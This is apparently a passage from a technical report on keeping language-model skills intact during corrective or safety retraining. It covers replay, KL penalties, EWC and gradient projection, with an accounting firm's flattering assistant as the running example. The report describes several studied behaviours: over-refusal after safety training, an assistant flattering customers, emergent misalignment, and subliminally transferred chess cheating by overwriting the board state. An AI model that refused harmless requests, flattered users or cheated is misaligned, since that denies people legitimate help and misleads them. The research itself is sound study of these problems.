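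They tried this with the fixed refusals and with two other published sets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, whose examples reason about the request before refusing. The table gives average reasoning accuracy in percent. The last column gives the share of the tax that remained, which is the loss after training on the rewritten examples divided by the loss after training on the originals.

| Model and examples | Before | Original examples | Rewritten examples | Tax remaining |
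|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, fixed refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 23% |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 42% |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 80% |
| s1.1-32B, fixed refusals | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 39% |

(The average for s1.1-32B differs from the earlier one because the researchers used a different group of tests.)

Retraining on the rewritten examples left s1.1-32B nearly as safe as retraining on the originals, with average safety scores of 93.9% and 97.0% respectively. Most of the gap came from a test of disguised harmful requests, where the model scored 82.0% with the rewritten examples and 91.6% with the originals. Developers therefore still have to choose between a little more safety and a little more reasoning ability, though the trade-off is much milder than before.

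It is less certain why rewriting works. Xie and colleagues found that the more a model's answers to math problems drifted from its original ones, the more accuracy it lost. This correlation is weak evidence that drift causes the loss, because a model that answers a math problem in one line will both score badly and differ from the original. Their experiment with partial rewriting gives stronger evidence. They kept the number of examples at 600 and raised the share of rewritten ones from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

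Besides changing the vocabulary, however, rewriting replaced a repeated sentence with many different ones. The gains were largest for the fixed refusals and for R1-ACT, whose examples all have the same three-step structure, and smallest for STAR-1. Much of the benefit may come from breaking up a rigid template, and the rest from matching the model's own style.

Both explanations lead to similar advice for the accounting firm. Candid replies that all open with the same warning could teach the assistant to put that warning in every reply. Replies that the assistant phrased itself, and that vary with the customer's budget, should do less damage. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments tried to correct flattery.

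### Removing the conflict from each training step

Another approach changes the update rather than the examples. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on harmful prompts and ordinary reasoning problems together. A grader scored each reply to a harmful prompt on whether the reasoning identified the danger, whether any part of the reply was harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and whether the answer gave useful and safe advice. For mathematics and code, the reward came from checking the answer or running the program.

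At every step the training program computes a safety gradient and a reasoning gradient. It changes the safety gradient only when the two interfere, meaning that their dot product is negative, and then removes the part that causes the conflict:

corrected safety gradient = safety gradient − (safety · reasoning ÷ reasoning · reasoning) × reasoning gradient

In the two-weight model, protecting the old task halves the speed of learning the new one. After one step on the new task, the weights were (1.2, 1), the old task's gradient was (0.2, 0.2) and the new task's was (−1.8, 0). Their dot product is −0.36, and the old gradient's product with itself is 0.08. Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction −4.5, so the corrected new gradient is (−1.8, 0) + 4.5 × (0.2, 0.2), or (−0.9, 0.9). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (1.29, 0.91). The old answer, which is the sum of the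 weights, stays at 2.2, while the new answer rises from 1.2 to 1.29. Without the correction, the new answer would have risen to 1.38. Sun and colleagues limit this slowdown by choosing reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient.

The protection is exact only for very small steps, though Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on the damage that larger steps can do. It also covers only the abilities that the reasoning problems use, so a model that practices mathematics and code during its safety training has no such guarantee for its Korean or bookkeeping skills.

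On average, reasoning and knowledge survived almost intact. The table compares three models, all from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family, before and after the training.

| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.63% to 85.29%, while the share of test cases in which its reasoning correctly identified the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. This is evidence that a safety tax as large as the 31 points s1.1-32B lost is not inevitable.

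The 7B model's average fell by less than a point, but its score on one coding test dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%. The gradient correction does not explain most of the improvement over earlier methods. Without it, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on the coding test. Other safety methods tested on the same model, including reinforcement learning with a single safety score, reduced its general ability by only about two to six points. The size of the loss depends heavily on the model, the tests and the training recipe.

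The larger remaining problem is false refusals. Before safety training, the 7B model refused 4.67% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Afterward, it refused 47.67%. Adding harmless prompts to the training and rewarding the model for answering them lowered the rate to 22.33%, still nearly five times the original. Mathematics and coding tests don't measure this problem because their questions don't sound dangerous.

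## Can replaying old material protect skills without protecting the fault?

Replay, which means mixing old material into new training, protected Hetherington and Seidenberg's addition network from catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and it also works in language models. It is harder to use for a correction, because the accounting firm's old material includes the flattery the firm wants to remove.

### Stored examples and stored outputs

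The simplest kind of replay keeps some examples from earlier training and adds a few of them to each new batch. The model then minimizes

total loss = loss on new examples + λ × loss on replayed examples

where λ (lambda) sets how much the old examples count. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, tried this on three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics, and tested it on broad knowledge and both kinds of mathematics. Without replay, the Qwen model averaged 52.1%. Replaying old examples at fixed intervals raised this to 52.8%, and the researchers' own schedule raised it to 54.5%. Their schedule works like a set of flash cards. It estimates how well the model still remembers each example, replays the weakest ones most often and gradually lengthens the gaps between reviews. The gains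 over no replay were about two points in all three models, perhaps because the three stages overlap and left little forgetting to prevent.

Another kind of replay stores what the network answered as well as what it was asked. A label records only that a handwritten digit is a 2. The network's scores may also show that this 2 looks rather like a 3, and researchers call such extra information *dark knowledge*. In the method of Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, the training program saves the raw scores *z* that the network gave to an input *x* and later penalizes any drift from them:

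total loss = loss on new examples + α × average of ‖*z* − *h*(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the current scores, α is the weight of the penalty, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. If the network once scored three classes (4, 2, 0) and now scores them (3, 2, 1), the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Scores saved in the middle of training can be poor, so a variant also trains on the correct labels of the stored examples.

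Buzzega and colleagues compared both versions with 11 other methods on sequences of image-recognition tasks, and their versions did best in almost every setting. In one sequence, a network learned ten kinds of object two at a time. With no protection against forgetting, it ended with 19.6% accuracy, against 92.2% for a network that learned all ten together.

The firm can edit faults out of a stored reply before replaying it, but stored scores record what the old model did, including its faults.

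### How InstructGPT recovered lost skills

OpenAI used replay when training InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies written by people, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that predicted which replies people would prefer. The reinforcement learning lowered the model's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use less aligned models.

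Their remedy was to train on ordinary pretraining text at the same time. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, was

reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) + γ × ln(probability of pretraining text)

The middle term is a KL penalty, which compares each reply's probability under the new model with its probability under the model from before reinforcement learning. The last term is replay, and γ sets its strength.

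Replay reduced the performance losses on every test and lifted the model above GPT-3 on one of them, although it still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation. People liked its replies about as much as before. OpenAI also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead, but this cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores. This is probably because the penalty applied to replies to customers' prompts, the same replies the reward was meant to change, whereas the pretraining text exercised the old skills without showing the model how to answer a customer.

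Retraining GPT-3 with replay to produce the largest InstructGPT model also took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Replaying text the model writes itself

OpenAI had GPT-3's pretraining data, but a firm that adapts somebody else's model usually has no access to such data. A language model, however, can write text that resembles what it was trained on. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used this as replay. They froze a copy of the old model, let it generate text, and trained the new model on

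total loss = loss on new examples + λ × KL(old ‖ new)

where the KL term is the divergence from the old model's next-token probabilities to the new model's, measured on the generated text.

In one small experiment, a transformer with 2 million weights learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: adding, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and adding but keeping only the last three digits of the sum. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. In a second run, the researchers froze a copy of the model before each new task and used the copy to generate problems and answers from the earlier tasks. With these mixed into the training data, the model forgot none of the earlier tasks, even though no examples from them had been stored.

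The method also worked on ordinary language. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With λ set to 10, the KL penalty led to less forgetting than any other method they tried, and generated text worked as well as the real pretraining text.

Replay material is harder to get from an assistant, because its later training teaches it to answer prompts rather than write them. If the firm supplies the prompts, it has to guess which ones cover everything the model knows. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small assistant, only the marker that opens a document. The assistant responded with text like its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program.

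They then fine-tuned this assistant on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured forgetting by its average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it Verilog but lowered its test scores. A KL penalty on text the assistant had generated prevented almost all of this loss. So did a KL penalty on *substitute data*, which was pretraining text from a different model family. The researchers used it because Llama's own pretraining data is not public.

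Replacing the KL penalty with ordinary next-token training on the same substitute data caused more forgetting than no replay. The gradient for a single word helps explain why. Suppose the old model gives "tax" a probability of 0.7 and "rent" 0.3 after a certain phrase. In next-token training, the gradient for a word's score is the word's current probability, minus 1 if the word comes next. For "tax", the gradient is −0.3 when "tax" comes next and +0.7 when "rent" does.

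- In text the old model wrote, "tax" comes next 70% of the time, so the average gradient is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.
- In a different body of text, "tax" might come next only 40% of the time. The average is then 0.4 × (−0.3) + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.3, so training steadily lowers the score of "tax".

The KL penalty's gradient is the new model's probability minus the old model's, so on any text it is zero until the new model changes. The penalty therefore only resists change, while next-token training on substitute data amounts to a second new task. On the model's own text, the two gradients agree on average. But next-token training treats each sampled word as the only correct answer, which makes its gradient noisier in small batches, and Marek and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the two methods to this noise.

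### Speed, and a floor set by capacity

Replay also made training faster. In small models that moved from English to Spanish, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but required proportionally more steps, and below a certain rate the extra steps brought no further benefit. When Marek and colleagues mixed replayed text into each batch, they could use a high learning rate to reach the same skill in Spanish much sooner, without the forgetting that a high rate usually causes. In most of their experiments, the replay batch was a quarter the size of the new one, so it added little computation.

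No amount of replay helped models that were already at capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained one such model on 20 tokens per weight, which is close to the usual recommendation, and another on 17,000 tokens per weight, or about 100 billion tokens. The first improved its Spanish under a KL penalty without losing English. The second could gain Spanish only by losing English, and changing λ only changed how much of each it kept. Small or heavily trained models never reached the target level of Spanish within 100 passes through the data when the penalty was strong, and when it was weak they reached the target but forgot severely.

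Developers train some small models this heavily, up to 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheap to run, but these models may be harder to correct. Still, replay made more difference than model size in these experiments, and larger models forgot less at equal pretraining loss.

Marek and colleagues ran most of their tests on models with at most 46 million weights, and only the Verilog test used a model with a billion. They inferred how full a model was from its size and training instead of measuring it directly. They also did not test a correction. Nothing in the old text contradicted the Spanish, mathematics or Verilog that the models learned, whereas the assistant's old answers to an unsound budget contradict the corrected ones.

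### The old fault returns with the old skills

Suppose that, when customers ask for an opinion on a weak plan, the assistant flatters them in 30% of its answers. The firm's new examples contain no flattery, so the correction pushes the rate toward 0%. The firm also replays the old model's answers to the same prompts, with weight λ. If *q* is the new model's rate of flattery, and each answer counts simply as flattering or candid, the total loss is

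−ln(1 − *q*) + λ × [−0.3 × ln *q* − 0.7 × ln(1 − *q*)]

The first part is the loss on the new examples, which are all candid. The part in brackets is the loss on the old answers, 30% of which flatter. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*q* = 0.3λ ÷ (1 + λ)

This is the share of flattery in the combined training data, with one part candid answers and λ parts old ones. At λ = 1, the assistant still flatters in 15% of its answers. At λ = 10, the weight that protected mathematics models well, it flatters in 27%, so the correction achieves almost nothing. To reach 1%, the firm would have to lower λ to about 0.03, which leaves hardly any protection. A larger model would not help, because the loss itself is contradictory.

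The KL penalty produces the same compromise as replayed text, since the two are equal on average when the old model wrote the text. They differ if the firm first deletes every old answer that flatters. The remaining answers are all candid, so replaying them with the next-token loss no longer opposes the correction. The same filter doesn't help with a KL penalty if the choice between praise and criticism falls on the first word of the answer. The old model gave words of praise a 30% chance at that point, even in the conversations where it went on to be candid, and the penalty pushes the new model to keep that 30%.

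The table gives the resulting rate of flattery for a few designs. For instance, a filter that catches half of the flattering answers reduces their share from 30% to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 17.6%.

| Replay on the same prompts | Flattery at λ = 1 | Flattery at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, either loss | 15% | 27% |
| Filter catches half, next-token loss | 9% | 16% |
| Filter catches 90%, next-token loss | 2% | 4% |
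| Filter catches everything, next-token loss | 0% | 0% |
| Filter catches everything, KL penalty | 15% | 27% |

This is awkward, because the KL penalty protected skills better in the Verilog test. One way to keep the penalty is to change which prompts are replayed. If only one replayed conversation in twenty asks for an opinion, the weight on opinion prompts falls from 10 to 0.5, and the compromise falls from 27% to 10%. The firm could also leave out requests for an opinion altogether and replay questions about tax and arithmetic, or the kind of text that Llama wrote without a prompt. Nothing in the replay would then directly oppose the correction, but the firm would have no direct protection for good behavior on opinion prompts, such as encouraging sound plans.

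### Penalties on the very prompts being changed

An experiment on the reverse of corrective retraining, where the old model is good and the new data is at fault, shows how strongly a KL penalty can resist change. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, asked how a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could prevent this spread without stopping customers from teaching the models what they want.

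They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly bad answers, about code, law, medicine and security. Some runs added a KL penalty for diverging from the original model on the training examples. Others *interleaved* harmless examples from a general instruction set, amounting to 5% of the data. This is a form of replay that uses substitute material. The table averages the results over the four sets. Bad answers within the trained subject count as successful learning here because they stand for whatever the customer wanted to teach.

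| Training | Bad answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty stopped most of the spread but also blocked almost half of what the training was supposed to teach. Harmless examples stopped the spread about as well without blocking any of the intended learning. They covered other prompts, so they did not contradict the new data. These results come from single runs, though the larger 32-billion-weight model showed a similar pattern.

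Kaczér and colleagues also tested a harmless task that, like a correction, requires new answers to familiar questions. They swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication, and trained the model to simplify expressions under the new rules. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three harder levels. With a KL penalty weighted at only 0.1, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, where it had started. By the reasoning used for flattery, a model that starts out certain of the old answer should, at that weight, end up giving the new one 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, of the time. That calculation describes where training would eventually settle, and it can evidently understate how strongly a penalty keeps a model from changing before then.

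The penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Faroese was new to the model, as Verilog was to Llama, so learning it contradicted little of the model's old behavior.

The choice of harmless examples also matters for corrections. Adding more random examples made the model less coherent, but adding more answers written by the original model did not. This fits the Verilog result, where next-token training on somebody else's text did damage. To select better examples, Kaczér and colleagues trained several deliberately misaligned copies and looked for answers to which these copies assigned much lower probability than the original did. They then removed refusals, which had made the model's other answers less coherent. The firm could similarly compare its flattering assistant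 with a roughly corrected copy and replay good answers to which the copy assigns much higher probability. Nobody has tested this for flattery.

### Can a fault pass through harmless text?

Replaying other prompts works only if the answers to them don't carry the fault. Research on *subliminal learning*, an effect Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, suggests that they may. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the *teacher*, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the *student*, on the rest, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names cats.

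The effect extends beyond preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess program, for instance by overwriting the board state. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the untrained model. In another experiment, a teacher learned to count letters in a string of words. Students trained on its answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. Unrelated text can therefore carry skills as well as faults. This may be part of why text from an empty page protected Llama's knowledge so broadly, but it is also a reason to expect such text to protect flattery.

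Transfer is strongest when teacher and student are the same model, as in self-generated replay. The letter-counting skill did not pass from a Qwen model to one from a different family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers most easily by learning the same shift, and it picks up the love of cats as a result.

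Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments it appeared only when they trained a low-rank adapter rather than all the weights, and it faded if the adapter was very small or very large. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 12.9% when the test left the prompt out. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

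Tang, Anand and Paulo replied in October 2026 with *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found transfer in a small model (160 million weights) when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. When teacher and student were the same model, the student came to favor the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those runs. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of less than one point.

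The part of their study closest to replay used a KL penalty. The student wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and the penalty pulled its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. The researchers screened the text for the animal and related words, but the preference still passed to the student. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for the animal's name at every position, whether or not the name appears. In a version that used only the ten most likely tokens at each position, removing the animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it. Similarly, the flattering assistant's probabilities give words of praise a little extra weight in many places where no praise follows.

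Text passes on a teacher's behavior less efficiently than probabilities do. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its number lists. Students given the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 lists answered in French 23.5% of the time after a woman's name and never otherwise. With only the written numbers, a student needed 4.5 million lists, and its rate peaked at 17.0%.

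Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the effect of prompt choice in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give harmful answers in one subject, such as medical advice, and used it as a teacher for a clean copy. The student's training prompts were either harmless everyday requests or mathematics problems. For the everyday requests, another model removed any harmful answers the teacher wrote. The table shows how often the students gave harmful but coherent answers. The teacher did so 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%.

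| What the student learned from | Everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Text the teacher wrote | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's probabilities for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's probabilities for the teacher's text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Filtering the everyday answers left most of the fault in place. Mathematics problems passed on much less of it, although the students saw six times as many of them, but they still raised the rate of harmful answers to several times its original level. For the accounting firm, replaying arithmetic should be safer than replaying general conversation, though both would probably carry some of the fault. The comparison isn't exact, because these students started without the fault and acquired it, whereas the firm's assistant starts with the fault while new examples train it out. None of these experiments combined replay with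 a correction, so how much of the fault would survive is unknown.

For flattery, the evidence comes from deliberately selected data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a small model scored 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and the researchers kept the 25,000 pairs best suited to transmit flattery. Training on these pairs made other models more likely to change their answers to factual questions to suit the user's opinion. Training on a random selection from the same collection had less effect.

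Filtering examples by their influence on the student might work better than filtering them by content. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, estimated how much each training example or token had contributed to a student's new preference for an animal, then removed the most influential ones. This worked well for some combinations of model and animal and hardly at all for others. A more reliable method masks the tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written something different, about 10% of the data. To use it, the firm would first have to build versions of the teacher that differ only in the trait.

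### Replaying a model without the fault

Since the trait comes from the teacher, the firm can also change the teacher. Askin and colleagues took models they had made harmful and trained them under a teacher that was not harmful, using everyday requests unrelated to safety. All three methods brought harmful answers back close to the original level. This repair may have been easier than a real correction, because the harmful behavior had only recently been added to models with extensive safety training.

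A clean reference model can also limit a fault that arrives with useful data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained five models on school mathematics solutions written by a teacher model that favored a particular animal. They added a KL penalty for diverging from the untrained student, at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then declining to zero. On average, the penalty cut the rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the models gained 22.2 points in mathematics, against 23.0 without it. One of the five, Llama-3-8B, gained 7 points less in mathematics with the penalty. A penalty applied only late in training did worse on both measures.

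If the flattery entered in a recent round of training, the firm may have a clean reference in the version from before, provided it kept a copy. That version lacks anything useful the assistant has learned since, and replaying its answers on every kind of prompt would remove those skills, just as replaying the current version's answers preserves the flattery. The firm could instead use the old version as the reference for requests for an opinion and the current one for tax and bookkeeping, but it would have to sort its prompts into the change list and the keep list. If the assistant has flattered customers since its first post-training, no clean version exists, and the firm has to write or select the candid answers itself.

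## Can penalties and smaller training steps keep old skills in place?

Replay needs old material, and the accounting firm's old material contains flattery. Other methods use little or no old material and instead penalize the model for changing or limit what each training step may do. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) sorts such methods by their *anchor*, the reference that limits how the new model changes, which can be old data, the old model's outputs or its old weights. A method can preserve only what its anchor captures. Smaller training steps have no explicit anchor, but in recent tests on language models they protected old skills better than a simple penalty on weight changes.

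### Tying each weight to its old value

The best-known weight anchor is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues developed at DeepMind and described in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). EWC relies on the fact that a large network can solve a task with many different weight settings, so some solution to a new task B probably lies close to the solution the network has already found for an old task A.

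To look for it, they treat training as a search for the weights *w* that are most probable given the data from both tasks. If the two sets of data are independent, Bayes' rule gives

ln P(*w* | A and B) = ln P(B | *w*) + ln P(*w* | A) − constant

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed, so it needs only new data. Everything that task A contributes is in the second term, which is too complicated to compute exactly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centered on the old weights *w*\*. Training on A has finished there, so the slope of the old loss is zero, and the useful information is its curvature, or how fast the loss rises as a weight moves away. They also ignore interactions between weights, which leaves

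total loss = loss on B + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of *F*ᵢ × (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Each weight now behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value. The spring's stiffness depends on the weight's *Fisher information*, *F*ᵢ, which estimates how much performance on task A depends on that weight. *F*ᵢ is the average squared gradient of the log probability of the model's answers. Squared gradients take little computation, and near a minimum of the loss their average approximates the curvature.

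Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits in three successive tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved the first task much better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes more for weights that matter more to earlier tasks, it learned all three. They then trained one network on ten Atari games in sequence, scoring each game up to a maximum of one point for human-level play. With plain training, the total never rose above one point. With EWC, the network learned many of the games, though not as well as ten separate networks did.

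### What separate springs miss

The two-weight model shows the weakness of this approximation. At weights (1, 1) it correctly answers 2 to the old input (1, 1), and it must now learn to answer 3 to the input (1, 0). Raising either weight by 1 raises the old answer by 1, so both weights have an importance of 1. With λ = 1, the total loss is

½(*w*₁ − 3)² + ½(*w*₁ − 1)² + ½(*w*₂ − 1)²

The new example pulls *w*₁ toward 3 and the penalty pulls it back toward 1, so it stops at 2. Nothing pulls on *w*₂, which stays at 1. At (2, 1) the new answer is 2 instead of 3 and the old answer is 3 instead of 2, so the model is wrong by 1 on both tasks. Changing λ only shifts error from one task to the other, because the error is 2λ ÷ (1 + λ) on the new task and 2 ÷ (1 + λ) on the old one, and these always add up to 2. At λ = 9, the model is wrong by 1.8 on the new task and by 0.2 on the old one.

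Yet the old answer depends only on the sum of the weights, so a rise in one can offset a fall in the other. The full Fisher matrix captures this because it has an entry for every pair of weights. In this model all its entries are 1, and the penalty becomes

½ × (change in *w*₁ + change in *w*₂)²

Raising *w*₁ by 2 and lowering *w*₂ by 2 now adds no penalty, so training settles at (3, −1), which is correct on both tasks. Penalizing each weight separately adds ½ × (4 + 4) = 4 for the same change.

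EWC uses only the matrix's diagonal, one number per weight, because the full matrix for a model with a billion weights would have a billion billion entries. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that estimating and storing the full matrix still takes too much computation and memory for large language models. Using only the diagonal can lose a lot of information. In a network for which the full matrix was available, *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports an overlap of about 0.09 between the diagonal and the full matrix, on a scale where 1 means they are proportional. The overlap for equal springs was 0.01. EWC led to less forgetting than plain training but more than the full matrix did. The diagonal fails even in the two-weight model, where the overlap is 0.71.

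*Natural continual learning* (2021) describes a compromise that builds an approximate matrix out of much smaller ones, which keeps some of the interactions between weights. Sometimes a single direction may be enough, as in the two-weight model, where the whole penalty depends on the direction (1, 1). *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that diffusion models, a type of image generator, come close to this case. Hidekel and Raviv found that a handful of directions explained most forgetting in small classifiers, which suggests that such cases may not be unusual.

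The diagonal Fisher estimate can also wrongly rate weights as unimportant. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. Noise that avoided the important weights lowered the score less than noise spread evenly. But noise confined to changes that the estimate rated as harmless lowered the score just as much as noise that merely avoided the important weights.

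Results in language models resemble the two-weight example. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tested EWC while continuing a model's pretraining on new subject matter, and found that it reduced forgetting but severely limited new learning. Using Fisher information to choose the training data reduced forgetting more than EWC did and allowed more new learning.

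### Matching the old model's outputs or internal states

Another anchor is the old model's behavior. In the method of Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, an image classifier learns a new set of categories without any of its old training pictures. Before training, the program runs the old network on each new picture and records the probabilities it gives to the old categories. Training then minimizes

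total loss = loss on new labels − λ × sum over old categories of *p*′ × ln *q*′

where *p*′ is the recorded probability of a category and *q*′ the current one, after both have gone through an adjustment. The adjustment takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, so the less likely categories count for more.

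The recorded answers are a good substitute for the old data only if the new pictures exercise the old skill. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new pictures may sample the old task poorly, but their method still preserved old accuracy well. Another group with a nearly identical method saw much larger losses and concluded that old data is necessary. Li and Hoiem think the results differ mainly because they began with a network trained on a large dataset and added small ones, while the other group did the reverse.

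A related method, Less Forgetting Learning, anchors the internal states instead. It freezes the old output layer and adds a penalty for moving the activity *h* of the layers below it, which can take the form

λ × ‖*h*old(*x*) − *h*new(*x*)‖²

Li and Hoiem found that it learned new tasks less well than matching outputs did.

Their classifier has separate outputs for old and new categories, so it can keep its old outputs for a picture while learning a new label for it. A language model lacks this advantage because it gives all its answers through one set of outputs. The two-weight model has the same limitation. Its old answer to the new input (1, 0) was 1 and the new target is 3, so giving the old output and the new target equal weight stops *w*₁ at 2 and leaves *w*₂ at 1, the same weights that the separate springs produced. In Kaczér and colleagues' arithmetic-symbol experiment, a KL penalty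 on the prompts the model was relearning likewise stopped almost all learning.

### Removing the harmful part of each step

Gradient projection changes the training update and leaves the loss as it is. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that keeps a small memory of old examples. At each step, it computes one gradient for the new examples and another for a random sample of the memory. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the new gradient, using the formula that Sun and colleagues later applied to safety gradients. An earlier method, GEM, checks every old task separately and must solve a small optimization problem at each step. A-GEM checks only the average over the memory, which makes it far faster, but a gain on one old task can hide a loss on another.

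In the two-weight model, projection corrects the new answer and nearly preserves the old one. The old gradient is zero at (1, 1), so projection leaves the first step unchanged, and with a learning rate of 0.1 that step moves the weights to (1.2, 1). Every later step raises *w*₁ and lowers *w*₂ by the same amount, until the weights reach (3, −0.8). The new answer is then right, and the old one is 2.2 instead of 2. All of the error comes from the first step, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the old answer would end at 2.02.

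### Taking smaller steps

Smaller steps help even without projection. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three assistants with 3 to 4 billion weights each on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions. They measured general ability as the average score on tests of following instructions, school mathematics and coding. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent, for two learning rates. The second row adds a penalty that pulls every weight toward its old value with equal strength. The third uses the researchers' own method, which gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

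| Training | MedCalc, rate 0.000001 | General, rate 0.000001 | MedCalc, rate 0.000005 | General, rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| Equal springs | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| Less weight on improbable tokens | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

The higher learning rate gained 2.4 points on MedCalc and lost 31 points of general ability. The penalties made little difference at either rate, at least at the strength Lin and colleagues used.

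Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that a low learning rate reduces forgetting only partly because the model learns less. They fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each on conversations and compared them at the same training loss, so that they had learned the new data equally well. Those trained at higher rates had still forgotten more. Doubling the length of a step doubles the drift in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the reduction in loss. In the one-weight example at the start of this report, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.25 made the first step 2.5 times as long but reduced the loss by only 2.1 times as much.

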